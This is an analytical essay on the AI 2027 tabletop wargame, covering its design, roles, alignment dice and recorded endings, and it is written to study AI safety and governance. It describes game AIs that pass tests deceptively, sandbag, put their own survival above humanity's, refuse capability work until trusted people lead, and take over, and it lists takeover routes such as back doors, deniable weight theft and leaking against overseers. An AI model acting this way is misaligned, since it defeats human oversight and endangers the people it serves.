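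The best reply is that the games test what people would choose if the premises were true, not whether the premises are true. A hospital's cyberattack exercise can expose a gap in its plans without showing how likely an attack is. Similarly, a game can show that an American president and a Chinese leader both want a deal but cannot find a way to enforce it, even if the facilitator expected them to fight. By Kokotajlo's account, the leaders of both countries were often keen to negotiate. That is good evidence for this reply, because if players had merely acted out the organisers' story, the American side would have turned China down, as it does in the race ending.

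This works for the choices of human actors, within limits. Most players are not politicians, and none of them will lose a real election or war by choosing badly. Their choices also depend on the premises they are given. OpenBrain's argument for keeping Agent-4 running is that DeepCent is only two months behind. If the gap were two years, a three-month pause would use up an eighth of OpenBrain's lead, and the same players might vote the other way. So a result about what people choose applies to the scenario the facilitator described, and the only way to find out how far it generalizes is to play again with different premises.

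The reply is weaker about the consequences of those choices. Players can agree to a pause, but the facilitator decides whether inspectors catch a cheat and whether three extra months are enough to align an AI. A game in which a pause saves everyone shows that players could agree to one, but whether it would have saved anyone still depends on the same disputed beliefs about AI.

The reply hardly works for the AI character. A person playing a superintelligence has no real examples to draw on, whereas a person playing the president is imagining another human being and has a long record of real presidents to consult. If the AI in a game bides its time and then takes over, the organisers learn what a clever human thinks such an AI would do, and most of the players had ideas about that before they arrived.

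## The published exercise: starting state, rounds and human roles

Since 2025 the AI Futures Project has offered its exercise to the public. People fill in a form on its site to run a game themselves or have the group run one for them. The group recommends four hours and 8 to 14 players. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, described a game in which about a dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team and played 30-minute rounds, each representing a few months.

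A four-hour game fits at most eight such rounds. If the facilitator needs an hour to explain the game and discuss it afterwards, there is time for six. Each round covers one to three months, so six rounds cover six to 18 months of the story. Some games take longer than planned, and a player who commented on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's essay, remembered one that took more than six hours.

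### Why the game opens in April 2027

The exercise opens just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose this point partly because they think a major government is unlikely to intervene before somebody builds an automated research engineer. They also think that the race is getting tighter and that no AGI company is likely to have good enough security soon to prevent theft by China. They expect major governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027, and forecasts are least reliable about such decisions.

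These assumptions save players from spending the first hour debating early safety laws or acting out the theft, but the assumptions also depend on one another. Lifland explained on AXRP that, in the story, China is well behind until it steals the weights, and that it decides to steal them because OpenBrain is close to automating coding. An organiser who doubts the theft can't just delete it from the opening, because the race would then be much looser and the American players would lose their main reason for not slowing down.

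April 2027 is still a few months away, so the events of 2026 can only show whether the world is heading towards the starting state. The assumption about governments has held up so far. The European Union acted early with a Code of Practice, which the AI Futures Project described in September 2025 as the world's first frontier AI regulation, but the group thought that only the United States could make the world ready for AGI. The group was still campaigning for American regulation in 2026, which suggests that the United States had not yet adopted the rules the group wanted. It published tentative proposals in August, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, and in November the group published a concrete proposal for controlling the pace of the leading companies.

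The assumption about security is harder to check from outside, because a company might not notice a theft, or might notice it and keep quiet. There is also little evidence about the race. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up doesn't show that the race is tightening, because a leader that speeds up extends its lead unless its rivals do the same.

Later games have changed the starting state. The Montréal session described in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* opens in January 2028, nine months later than the original. Its AI matches the company's best engineers at coding and human experts at a growing range of other tasks, which makes it more versatile than a superhuman coder needs to be. The listing doesn't mention a theft. The later date suits forecasters whose dates had moved later, but the November forecast has since made it out of date. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, an AI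 at the level of a good employee is too weak a starting point for January 2028.

The new start date can bring a US presidential election into the game. Six rounds starting in April 2027 end by October 2028 at the latest, just before the election. Six long rounds starting in January 2028 run into the middle of 2029, past the election and the inauguration, so the person playing the president has to think about voters and perhaps about handing a half-finished treaty to a successor.

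### The human roles

The roles vary a little from game to game. Adler's game split the American government between a president and a chief of staff, and the games at The Curve had players for Congress and for NATO and the US allies.

Readers who want more detail have had to ask for it. One wrote, in reply to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a 2025 call for a developer, that the AI 2027 summary contained "precious little mechanical information". Another, commenting on the game designer's essay, asked Kokotajlo for the rules, guessing that they were ready to publish. The group's website has the request form but no facilitator's guide. The scenario and players' accounts are therefore the clearest sources on each role's goals, knowledge and available actions, and much of this probably depends on how the player imagines such a person.

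The president has the most power and relies most on other people for information. The player controls the armed forces and diplomacy, can take over or merge companies, and has to stay ahead of China without starting a war or losing control of the AI. But the president learns what the AI can do mainly from the company that built it. At The Curve, a company's warning went unanswered because the president was busy with geopolitics. Having a second player as chief of staff should help, because one can listen to the company while the other negotiates with China.

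The company's leadership wants to stay ahead of its competitors and remain free to run its own business. It decides what the AI works on, how much computing power goes to safety research and who hears about a new model. It knows more about the AI's abilities than any other human player, though it doesn't know the AI's goals. Lifland gave AXRP two reasons why even a secretive chief executive might inform the government: the government can help protect the weights, and a company that hides very capable AI will be in trouble if officials find out later.

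The safety team sees the test results but has little formal power. It can ask for a delay, go to the government, resign or leak. In Adler's game, one man played the entire AI safety ecosystem, inside and outside the companies. This reduces the number of players, but it makes researchers and campaigners who often disagree act as one group unless the player deliberately splits them, as Labenz did at The Curve.

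A threat to resign gives employees less leverage as the AI becomes more able to replace them. In Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame*, a 2025 adaptation of the exercise to animal welfare, animal rights advocates organised a strike by vegan employees at a leading AI company over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until American companies built AGI, which made the employees replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. In the AI 2027 exercise, the company starts with an AI that already programs better than its engineers, so a walkout by engineers would do it little harm even in the first round. Safety researchers still have some leverage, because Congress and the public would see their departure as a sign that something is wrong.

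China wants to avoid a future in which the United States has superintelligence and China has nothing to bargain with. Its player starts with a stolen working copy of the American AI but far fewer chips to run it on. China can spy, sabotage data centres, threaten Taiwan or offer a treaty. It knows the stolen AI in detail but relies on its spies to learn what the Americans have built since. Waiting is dangerous for China because its knowledge of the other side gets worse every round.

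The US allies have the least to do. The NATO player at The Curve made a running joke of it. D. Scott Phoenix removed the European Union from The Endgame, his game for about 40 people, because its players apparently found so little to do, according to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*. The problem may be that these games leave out trade. In the Sentient Futures game, the EU blocked imports of chicken produced with a Chinese AI farming system, and China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. The EU later agreed to supply China with components for chips. A European player that can close its market and sell equipment has something both superpowers want, even without a leading AI company.

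The press and public know what companies announce and what insiders leak. They can publish, protest and pressure politicians, but a game that covers a few months rarely includes an election where they can use that pressure.

### Declaring and settling moves

Acting only on what a character knows takes some self-discipline, because a dozen people in one room overhear a lot. If China's player announces a secret cyberattack in front of everyone, the person playing the president has to act as though they don't know about it. The simplest way to avoid this is to tell the facilitator privately, on paper or in the corridor. Negotiations are easier to act out because two players can go and talk.

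The order of moves also matters, because players who declare their actions aloud in turn can react to everyone who spoke before them. For example, if the president moves guards from one data centre to another, China's player can speak next and attack the first without having to spy to find the gap. The web-based game that Contrary Research built for a retreat avoids this by having five teams submit their decisions privately before an AI game master works out all the results together. The AI Futures Project's public descriptions leave the order to the facilitator.

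Many moves take effect without a ruling, such as the chief executive putting the AI to work on research. When players contest an action, the facilitator in the Montréal version decides alone, with or without dice, whereas Labenz's group set the odds by averaging the players' estimates. Averaging takes longer but makes the result depend less on one person's beliefs, although the odds will be much the same if the players all share those beliefs.

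Dice also correct a bias that the scenario's authors noticed in their own writing. Lifland told AXRP that if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, and a writer picks the likeliest outcome every month, nothing extraordinary happens in the story. Over two years, the chance of at least one such event is about 52%. He thought *AI 2027* probably had too few of them. A facilitator who rolls for rare events will get them about as often as the odds imply, and doesn't have to defend any particular one as likely. This only works for events the facilitator thinks to roll for.

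The facilitator also has very little time. In a 30-minute round with 12 players, an equal split gives each player two and a half minutes, with no time for other discussion. In that time the facilitator has to understand the player's plan, consider what would stop it and choose a result. The player whose game took more than six hours wished for accurate responses to people's creative strategies and felt that the game master's "quick ad-hoc calls" had limited the simulation. That player had also tried The Endgame, which took an hour and a half, and thought they had learned about as much from it.

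Fixed rules would reduce some of this work for the facilitator. The game designer complained that The Endgame put no clear limit on what a player could do in a turn, and proposed giving everyone stocks of five resources: chip manufacturing, infrastructure, computing power, talent and money. A company that wanted to train a new model and build a factory would then have to check whether it had enough resources for both. But somebody would have to decide in advance how much progress a given amount of computing power produces. People disagree about that, and players would find it harder to challenge a number in the rulebook during a game than to challenge a facilitator's decision.

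The designer also wanted each side to have a way to win, because players might find a game without one unsatisfying. The AI Futures Project asks for realism instead. A victory condition would give players a reason to exploit gaps in the rules, and the organisers would learn how to win the game rather than how a government might behave.

### One round, as an illustration

Suppose 12 people play an invented first round covering April to June 2027. The facilitator explains that the company's AI makes its research go four times as fast as it would without AI, so the company will make a year of ordinary progress in those three months. China runs the same AI on fewer chips, and its research goes two and a half times as fast, so it will make seven and a half months of progress. If nobody intervenes, the American lead will grow by four and a half months.

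For ten minutes people walk around and talk. The chief executive tells the chief of staff how good the AI has become and asks for help guarding the data centres. The safety team reports that the AI answers some questions differently when it seems to think nobody is checking, and asks for a two-month pause. China's player takes the president aside and suggests talks on slowing down, then hands the facilitator a note saying that Chinese hackers will try to disable the company's largest data centre in May.

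Then the players announce what they will do. The chief executive refuses the pause but gives the safety team a tenth of the company's computing power. The president agrees to talks and sends government security experts to the data centres. The safety team decides to stay for one more round. The journalist has heard a rumour about the tests but can't confirm it, and publishes nothing.

The facilitator lets all of this happen and turns to the note. The hackers would have had an even chance against the company alone, but the government's experts are in place, so the facilitator sets their chance at 30% and rolls two dice that give a number from 1 to 100. The roll is 64, so the attack fails. The facilitator tells the president that someone tried to break in, without saying who, and opens the next round in July, as the Chinese delegation lands in Washington.

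The conversation between the chief executive and the chief of staff mattered more than anything else in the round. If the company had kept its progress secret, the attack would have had a 50% chance of success. Losing two months of work at the fourfold pace would have meant losing eight months of ordinary progress, more than the company gained on China in the entire round. The president now has to decide whether to accuse China, which could end the talks, or say nothing, which could invite another attack.

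### Who has played and who runs the games

The AI Futures Project says past participants include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. According to a profile by SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, the project has run the exercise for more than 200 people, including experts and policymakers. In Adler's game, the organisers selected people for their roles, and players drew on experience in fields such as AI and national security.

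A congressional staffer has seen how slowly a committee moves, and an AI company researcher knows who gets to see test results. Such players can correct the facilitator on points that a scenario writer would have to guess. But a staffer who plays the president has only worked near such decisions and still has to imagine making them. The players also probably take superintelligence more seriously than their colleagues do, since they chose to spend an afternoon acting out its arrival.

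The organisers report that many participants found the exercise helpful for thinking about how AGI might go. They haven't published a survey of participants.

Other groups run the exercise too. A local community for AI safety, ethics and governance runs the Montréal session and recommends *AI 2027* as background reading. Sentient Futures, an organisation that works on the future welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran the exercise once unchanged to learn the mechanics. It then wrote a new scenario about farming, tried it at a conference and revised it again for a game in Warsaw in September 2025. The AI Futures Project gave early advice, and the acknowledgements include Lifland and Jonas Vollmer.

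The Warsaw game had 19 players, five more than the original is meant for, and fitted four rounds into three hours. The organisers matched players' expertise to roles that included governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and animal advocates. The game had two problems that any new group is likely to meet. Players spent too much time on the AI race and too little on animals, and Sentient Futures said it would require more of their actions to concern animals next time. The advocates also arrived without a strategy, so the game could not really test one. Sentient Futures published its materials and instructions, so outsiders can copy its version more easily than the original.

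### The online version

The AI Futures Project wanted to reach far more people than facilitators could by running four-hour games. In 2025 Vollmer wrote on the funding site Manifund that the group might work on new versions: an online game for human players, an online game powered by language models, and a board game that people could order.

The group then advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. A person would play one role and language models could play the others, so nobody would have to facilitate. The group hoped that millions of people would eventually play through the takeoff and understand its risks. It expected the best online version to look and feel very different from the tabletop game but convey similar content. One reader urged it to allow any mixture of people and language models from the start, because a single-player game would be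 hard to convert later. Another reader had already spent a couple of months on a single-player exercise.

The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have released its online game. Its list of posts up to 18 November 2026 includes forecasts, policy proposals and a new scenario, but no announcement of the game. The group was busy with other work, and in April 2026 it described itself as mostly focused on research and writing for its next big scenario, which became *AI 2040*. Lack of money is probably not the main reason for the game's absence, since Vollmer reported in September 2025 that a $1.44 million grant and another $3.05 million from private donors had filled most of the funding gap.

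Contrary Research's game shows that the basic design can work. It is set in a world inspired by *AI 2027* and uses no dice. An AI game master narrates the results and creates new crises. The game still needs five teams of people, while the AI Futures Project wanted language models to play the other characters too.

The game designer doubted that 50 copies of an AI model could replace a room of people who act on emotion as well as incentives. A language model playing the president would answer every message promptly, unlike the president at The Curve, unless its designers made it act busy and forgetful. Its training data would also contain many stories about AI, perhaps including *AI 2027*, and it might follow their plots. But a game without human players can be run thousands of times. Its designers could change one assumption, such as the theft, and compare the results, which nobody can do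 with 30 games that each had different players.

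## Playing the AI: random goals and hidden misalignment

In players' accounts of the alignment roll, only the person playing the AI knew the result until the end of the game. The other players had to decide how much work, money and military power to give a character whose goals they didn't know.

Some exercises about AI have no AI player. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times with different participants, everyone plays a member of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They first face a massive cyberattack that the government is struggling to attribute, then receive more news about a week later in game time. Because the crisis is scripted, every group starts from the same events, which makes the four sessions easier to compare than games in which somebody improvises the AI. But a scripted AI can't respond to anything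 its writers didn't foresee, whereas a person playing the AI can accept a bargain the officials offer and then break it.

### The alignment roll

Steven Adler, who played the AI in a 2025 game, explained that the roll reflects uncertainty about whether the first powerful AI will share human values. He and the AI 2027 team believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The roll also keeps the other players' decisions hard. If the AI were always misaligned, anyone who had played before would demand a shutdown in the first round, and if it were always aligned, players would have much less reason to slow down.

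The draw can make the AI aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two. At The Curve, Kulveit's AI wanted roughly what humanity would want on reflection. In another of the group's games, the AI wanted to follow its specification, the developer's document on how it should behave, but was also prone to short-sighted "reward hacking", which means cheating to score well on the task at hand. A player in that game thought the mixture was optimistic. In a later game, "Optimal China", the AI sought power but kept to certain ethical limits.

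Mixed goals are hard for the safety team to diagnose. If an AI cheats on a programming task, the cheating may be a bad habit that more training will fix, or the first sign of something much worse. If the AI is helpful in every other way, its developers have little evidence to tell which.

The AI Futures Project says that the AGI sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned. Neither its public description nor the players' accounts include the table of goals or the odds of each, although the odds strongly affect how often humans lose.

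Adler described the roll as deciding the values his character would start with, but during a game the AI also helps to train more powerful successors. The game therefore needs a rule for setting the successors' goals, and that rule could matter as much as the odds. Suppose the first AI has a 30% chance of being misaligned and the game runs through four generations. If each AI passes its goals on to the next, the chance that humans ever face a misaligned AI stays at 30%. If the facilitator calls for a new roll each time at the same odds, the chance that at least one of the four is misaligned rises to 76%. The first rule assumes that an AI can reliably shape its successor's goals, and the second assumes that it can do so no better than the humans could. Researchers disagree about which assumption is more accurate.

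### What the other players can find out

The AI player does a lot of ordinary work in public. They answer the chief executive's questions, report research results and advise whoever asks. They can also tell the facilitator privately about anything the character does in secret, such as copying itself to another company's servers.

The safety team can order tests, but the AI player has much control over the results of behavioural ones. When Labenz tested the AI at The Curve, Anton, who was playing it, told him it had passed. This is realistic, because a model that recognises a test can choose its answers. A test that examines the model's internal workings is harder to stage, because the AI can't simply decide what the researchers will find. The facilitator has to judge how well such techniques would work by that date in the scenario and perhaps roll for the outcome.

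Players learn less from tests as the AI improves. Suppose misalignment is as likely as not at the start, and an aligned AI passes a given test 95% of the time. In the first round, a misaligned AI is still clumsy and passes 40% of the time, so a pass lowers the chance that the AI is misaligned from 50% to about 30%. Two rounds later, the AI spots nearly every test and passes 90% of the time even if it is misaligned. A pass now lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 49%. A failure raises it to 67%, so a third of the AIs that fail would be aligned.

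The players don't have long before this happens. In Adler's game, the AI became more capable with each 30-minute round, at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. If a game opens in April 2027 and each round covers three months, the third round begins in October, by which time the company in the written scenario depends on Agent-4. The safety team would have had two rounds, or one hour, to learn what it could from a weaker system.

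*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposes keeping the AI's abilities secret as well as its goals, so that human players might discover only in a crisis that it can take over military units. The AI players would start out able to do little more than watch, and would gain powers as companies released better models. The essay was partly a response to The Endgame, in which three people played the AI and playtesters were confused about what the three represented. Some thought they were a conscious superintelligence, and others thought they were a group of humans misusing powerful models. Players would need to respond very differently in each case, for example by arresting the humans in the second.

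Players can also mistake an aligned AI for a misaligned one. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know it. Whenever they tried to get more out of it, the AI player announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Its own side was horrified and took this as evidence of misalignment. After the game, the player explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition to the world after AGI. An AI that holds back to protect humanity looks much the same from outside as one that is waiting for a better moment to act against it.

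### Steven Adler's game

Adler published his account, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, on 24 June 2025. In the game, the dice produced a bad result for the humans. His AI wasn't evil, but if it ever had to choose between preserving itself and doing what was right for humanity, Adler was to have it preserve itself.

A goal like this may have no visible effect for much of a game. The AI can do research, advise the president and answer most questions truthfully, because none of that threatens it. The conflict comes when its developers want to retrain it, replace it or switch it off. The AI could pass a test of whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. To expose the problem, the safety team would have to make the AI choose between its survival and people's interests in a situation it believed was real.

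In a race, the player soon faces this choice. Adler's character got better each round at training more powerful AIs, so the company could have it build its own replacement. An AI that regards its successor as a continuation of itself may work hard on the project and try to pass on its goals. Otherwise, each improvement brings it closer to being switched off. The instruction on the card doesn't define survival, so the player decides which view the AI takes.

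A second player had the role of another rogue AI, held by the Chinese government, and the main struggle in the game was between the AIs. The goal Adler rolled makes such a struggle more likely. In the published exercise, China starts with a stolen copy of the American AI. The two copies can cooperate if both have the goal of human flourishing, but if each puts its own survival first, their goals differ even though their weights are identical, because each is trying to preserve a different AI.

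The number of people the organisers assigned to play the AIs may also have influenced whether the AIs united against humans or fought each other. One person playing every AI can coordinate them perfectly without exchanging messages, while two players each have to guess what the other wants, offer deals and worry about betrayal. Real AIs might find cooperation easier than two human players do if they can inspect each other's code, or harder if their developers keep them apart.

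Adler argued in April 2025 that AI companies should monitor how they use AI internally, because they rely on their own models to secure the systems those models run on. An AI with the goal he later rolled could use that security work to learn of a plan to replace it before the safety team had finished discussing the plan.

The AI Futures Project later wrote a scenario about a similar struggle, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, OpenBrain no longer dominates the American race, and two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind it going into 2027. The group said it made this change because several real companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. With a lead of only a month, several superhuman AIs exist at almost the same time, so the humans who discover that one of them is misaligned still have to deal with the others.

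### A person playing a superintelligence

An obvious objection to the role is that nobody can play a character much cleverer than themselves. Adler raised it himself, writing that his plans were "probably all worse" than those of a real superintelligence. The player also has far less time than the AI would. In three months, 4,000 copies of an AI would do a thousand years of labour between them, while the player has half an hour and spends much of it talking to other people.

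There is some evidence that players overlook strategies that even a thoughtful human could suggest. A reader of *AI 2027* asked why Agent-4, which is responsible for OpenBrain's cybersecurity, does so little when its developers are about to catch it. The reader suggested that it could have planted a back door in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights in a way it could deny, or leaked damaging information about the people who wanted to shut it down. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection the team had received so far. He said none of this had happened in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, though he suspected that the back door and the theft were riskier for the AI than they looked.

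Organisers can get round the problem by having the player choose what the AI attempts and the facilitator decide how likely a superintelligence would be to succeed. A player who isn't persuasive can still declare that the AI tries to persuade a senator, just as a player who can't program can declare that it tries to break into a server. This makes the AI stronger, but its strength depends on the facilitator's opinion.

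*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a wargame among well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. The AI went rogue so openly that the players had the clearest warning they could have hoped for, and they shut it down internationally by unplugging all the servers. This took a few months in the game, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players agreed that they had lost, because it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else by manipulating people, hacking, or using some method they would never think of. They didn't play out the AI's recovery, so a group that doubted a hidden AI could rebuild its power from a few machines could have gone through the same events and declared victory.

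A better reply is that the human player shows the least a cleverer AI could do. If Adler can take control by bribing a technician, so can such an AI, and the real danger is at least as great as the game suggests. But a game in which the AI fails shows little, because a better player might have succeeded.

Even the minimum depends on the opposition, because the humans also play below their real strength. A real president has intelligence agencies and thousands of staff, while the president in the game has perhaps a chief of staff and a few minutes to think. A takeover that depends on nobody checking a data centre's electricity bill may work in a room of twelve people and fail in a country where checking it is someone's job. The argument is strongest when the AI wins by a route that extra staff wouldn't have blocked. At The Curve, players handed over authority because they feared losing to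 someone who delegated sooner, and a larger staff doesn't remove that fear.

The objection also matters less early in the game. The AI starts the published exercise as a superhuman programmer, but a person can still reason about its position in the company much as they would about a very able employee's. By the final rounds, the player is mostly guessing. The first few months of a game, when humans still decide whether to keep the AI running, therefore deserve more weight than how a superintelligence wins at the end.

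Having more people play the AI would help a little. One reader of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggested letting an online audience play it together, because a crowd can work on many plans at once while each human character has a single player. This captures the AI's advantage of running many copies, but it doesn't make any player smarter, and somebody still has to choose among the plans.

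### Whether the role invites a takeover

A player whose card says they are a misaligned AI has seen films about such machines and has probably read essays about them. They have also given up an afternoon to take part in a crisis, so they are unlikely to spend it doing the AI's routine work. If they seize power, the organisers may have learned only that people know how a misaligned AI is supposed to behave.

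Players may already have views on the goal they draw. Thirteen days before his account of the game, Adler published an essay on whether ChatGPT would risk a user's life to avoid being shut down. In the subtitle, he warned that a survival instinct in AI is dangerous. Someone who has thought hard about the subject will probably play such an AI more carefully than a newcomer, but also more in line with existing theory.

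The usual defence is that power-seeking follows from the goals. An AI whose goal is to survive has a reason to control the people who could switch it off, and an AI whose goal is to cure diseases has a reason to acquire more laboratories and computers. Philosophers and AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals make some of the same intermediate steps useful. The argument may well be right, but players usually know it before the game, so when they act on it, they illustrate the argument without giving anyone a new reason to believe it.

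Players who depart from the expected story are more informative. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, every AI was misaligned, and the AIs refused to start the rapid self-improvement that leads to superintelligence because they didn't think they could control what they built. A player following the films would have gone ahead. The refusal makes sense because an AI with its own goals and no reliable way to pass them on has the same alignment problem as its developers. It may also have the same trouble stopping, because another company's AI might go ahead anyway.

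In the game where the AI combined its specification with reward hacking, the US administration took control of the leading company. The American AI wanted humanity to flourish but didn't trust the new leadership to want the same. It refused to do any more work on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. Here an AI with largely good values sought political influence, so the word "misaligned" on a card can't be the only thing that leads players to seek power.

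The game itself might still cause this behavior. The players representing China and the chief executive also want influence over events, because having none is dull, as the NATO player at The Curve found. People also chose to retell these stories because they were surprising, and gave few details in the online discussions where they came up. The stories show that some players depart from the usual script, but not how often.

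The organisers could find out more by changing the cards to read, for example, "you value finishing your assigned tasks above everything else", without mentioning whether anyone considers this aligned. Several people could then play the same goal in separate games, including some who had never read about AI takeover. If the AI took control in eight of ten games with a goal that safety researchers consider dangerous and in seven of ten with one they consider harmless, the goal would explain very little. If it took control in only one of ten games with the second goal, the defenders of the role would have a much better case. The dice already produce games with different goals, so the organisers could start by carefully recording each AI's goal and actions.

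The objection applies less to the human players' decisions, because they don't know what the card says and can only respond to how the AI behaves. In Labenz's game, they gave a helpful AI control of the armed forces during a war, and that decision didn't depend on whether the AI's player secretly wanted to take over.

### AI models as players

Another way to answer both objections is to let an AI model play the AI. A model can consider far more plans in half an hour than a person can, and it knows more about computer security than most people at the table. The organisers could also repeat the game easily, changing only the AI's goal each time. After The Curve, one reader said that having people play the AIs was a missed opportunity.

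In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built a platform in which language models play open-ended wargames. According to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), the models can play allies or adversaries, introduce new events in response to players' decisions, and run entire games without people. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* describes a race between four AI companies, each played by its own model, with Claude as Anthropic and Gemini as Google DeepMind. Each stage covers a year, and a three-tier jury evaluates the companies' behaviour and updates the simulated world.

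Military games give reasons for caution. When models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against one another in escalating crises, they used at least tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time and never surrendered, according to *AI 157 Burn the Boats*. Human experts in similar simulations were much less aggressive. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University, found that an off-the-shelf model in an Arctic wargame tended to behave too rationally, with too little allowance for the psychology of leaders or the politics of a regime, even though the game's designers had given it a simple account of Russia's priorities and constraints.

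These are serious faults in a model that plays a government. They may matter less in one that plays an AI, because it doesn't have to imitate voters or an ageing dictator. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that wargames played by language models provide data about language models, and that commentators misuse the results when they treat them as a guide to nuclear crises. For the AI role, data about language models is close to what the organisers want. A person playing a superintelligence has to imagine an unfamiliar kind of mind, while a language model is at least an earlier, related kind of system.

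A model can also write down its reasons as it plays. The study introduced in King's College London's *Shall we play a game* examined why its AI leaders acted as they did, including how far they trusted an opponent and what they remembered of earlier dealings. In an AGI game, such a record might show whether the AI seized a data centre because its goal required it or because it had decided that villains do such things. Few human players could reconstruct their motives that well after four hours of play, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones either.

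But using a model would not remove the second objection, and might make it worse, since a model may follow the AI stories in its training data more closely than a person would. Developers also train their models to avoid helping with deception and cyberattacks, so the model might refuse the part or play it too cautiously. A model that really had hidden goals would also have a reason to play badly, because a clumsy takeover attempt would reassure the people watching. They could not easily tell it from an honest attempt by a model that wasn't very good at the game.

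Snow Globe offers a compromise, because it can also give human players AI assistants. A person could keep the goal card and make the decisions while a model proposed plans and looked for weaknesses in them. The model would probably have found the back door and the deniable theft that the players missed. The facilitator would also need an assistant, since someone would have to rule on every plan the model produced.

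## How the games ended, and how often humans lost control

By July 2026 the AI Futures Project had run about 100 games, roughly three times the figure on its website. Kokotajlo gave the new total in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which also has the fullest account so far of how the games end. Most games started a few months before a company automates its AI research, either in the *AI 2027* scenario or in a version of it moved to 2028, 2029 or 2030. Players usually complete six or seven turns, which together cover about a year.

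The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have published a tally of the endings, so there is no reliable percentage for how often the AIs won. The evidence consists of Kokotajlo's recollections, a short summary on the group's site, and descriptions of a small number of games.

### Five kinds of ending

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI ends up in power and humans can't regain control. This can happen without a rebellion, because humans may already have put the AI in charge of everything that matters by the time it stops following their instructions.

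Sometimes humans give control away in the same manner, and the AI's goals turn out to roughly match their own. People may then live very well, but this depends on the AI's goals, since nobody could have stopped the AI if its goals had been different.

In a concentration of power, the AI still takes orders, but only from one person or a small group. In an effective pause, governments stop dangerous development before any AI can evade them, and the agreement holds. Several games reached a pause that came too late or was too loose to count as effective. The last kind of ending is a war between great powers, usually the United States and China.

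One game can fit several of these descriptions. Labenz's game at The Curve included a war over Taiwan and a mostly benign AI in charge of the American forces, so someone counting endings could classify it as a war, a loss of control or a happy ending.

The count depends heavily on whether it includes every loss of control or only disasters. Loss of control includes giving control to a friendly AI as well as a takeover by a hostile one. By that definition, humans lost control in both games at The Curve, although neither ended badly.

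### What usually happens

According to the AI Futures Project, most games end with somebody developing superintelligence. Every game has cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a third world war. In some games, governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company.

Some of these results are more informative about the players than others. The facilitator largely sets how quickly superintelligence arrives. Cyberattacks are unsurprising in a game that opens just after a successful theft, and hacking is the least risky hostile move available, since a player can try it every round without starting a war. Invading Taiwan is a much bigger decision, so it is more informative that some players chose it while others, with much the same opening, did not.

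Kokotajlo describes a typical game in more detail. The United States races China, the American companies race one another, and the president struggles with the companies for control. Other countries are slow to notice that they are about to lose their power, and the public gets very angry but usually achieves little. By the end, superintelligent AIs are rapidly transforming the world. He told 80,000 Hours that the AIs could usually take over easily if they were misaligned, because humans have encouraged them to improve themselves and put them in charge of more and more things to beat other humans.

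If the AIs could easily take over in the usual game, then humans in that game have already lost the ability to stop them, whatever the AIs' goals. This is the closest thing to an answer on how often humans lose control. How often the game ends badly depends on whether the AI is aligned. People survive when it is, and the problem is who commands it, but Kokotajlo said that games with a misaligned AI often end in a takeover. He also described many games in which leaders changed their minds and tried to shut everything down, generally too late.

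"Usually" and "often" could cover a wide range of numbers. In September 2025, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a good future at 25 or 30%, and warned listeners not to take the number too seriously. That estimate was about the real world, so it shouldn't be used to infer how often the games ended well.

### The games on record

The table lists the games for which a player or an organiser has said something specific about how they went. The "Plan A" games start with the United States and China having informally agreed to slow AI down. In "Optimal China", only China's government is worried enough to agree to this.

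| Date | Premise | The AI's goals | Ending | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, The Curve | Fast takeoff in 2026 | Close to what humanity would want on reflection (roll) | Loose pause; good outcome thanks to the AI | Mowshowitz |
| November 2024, The Curve | AI does everyday office work; China slightly behind | Mostly benign (roll) | War over Taiwan; AI given the US military; peace | Labenz |
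| By June 2025 | AI progress as in *AI 2027* | Own survival before humanity's good (roll) | Struggle between American and Chinese rogue AIs | Adler |
| Probably 2025, Washington | Based on *AI 2027* | Misaligned; roll not described | Worldwide shutdown, too late | *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* |
| Undated | *AI 2027* exercise | Aligned, unknown to the other players | AI held back to smooth the transition | Online discussion |
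| Undated | *AI 2027* exercise; US government takes over the company | Developer's specification plus a habit of cheating on tasks | AI refused to improve capabilities until people it trusted were in charge; final outcome not described | Online discussion |
| By July 2026 | Not described | Misaligned | AIs slowed research they couldn't make safe for themselves; final outcome not described | 80,000 Hours |
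| By July 2026 | Not described | Not described | AIs advised a pause and chief executives refused; final outcome not described | 80,000 Hours |
| By July 2026, three or four games | Not described | At least one rogue AI | Shutdown pact, secret national projects and a fugitive AI; time ran out | 80,000 Hours |
| By July 2026, about two games | Plan A | Misaligned | AI takeover after the slowdown ended | 80,000 Hours |
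| By July 2026 | Probably Plan A | Aligned | US president became dictator | 80,000 Hours |
| Undated | Plan A | Not described | Successful pause; humans won | A player |
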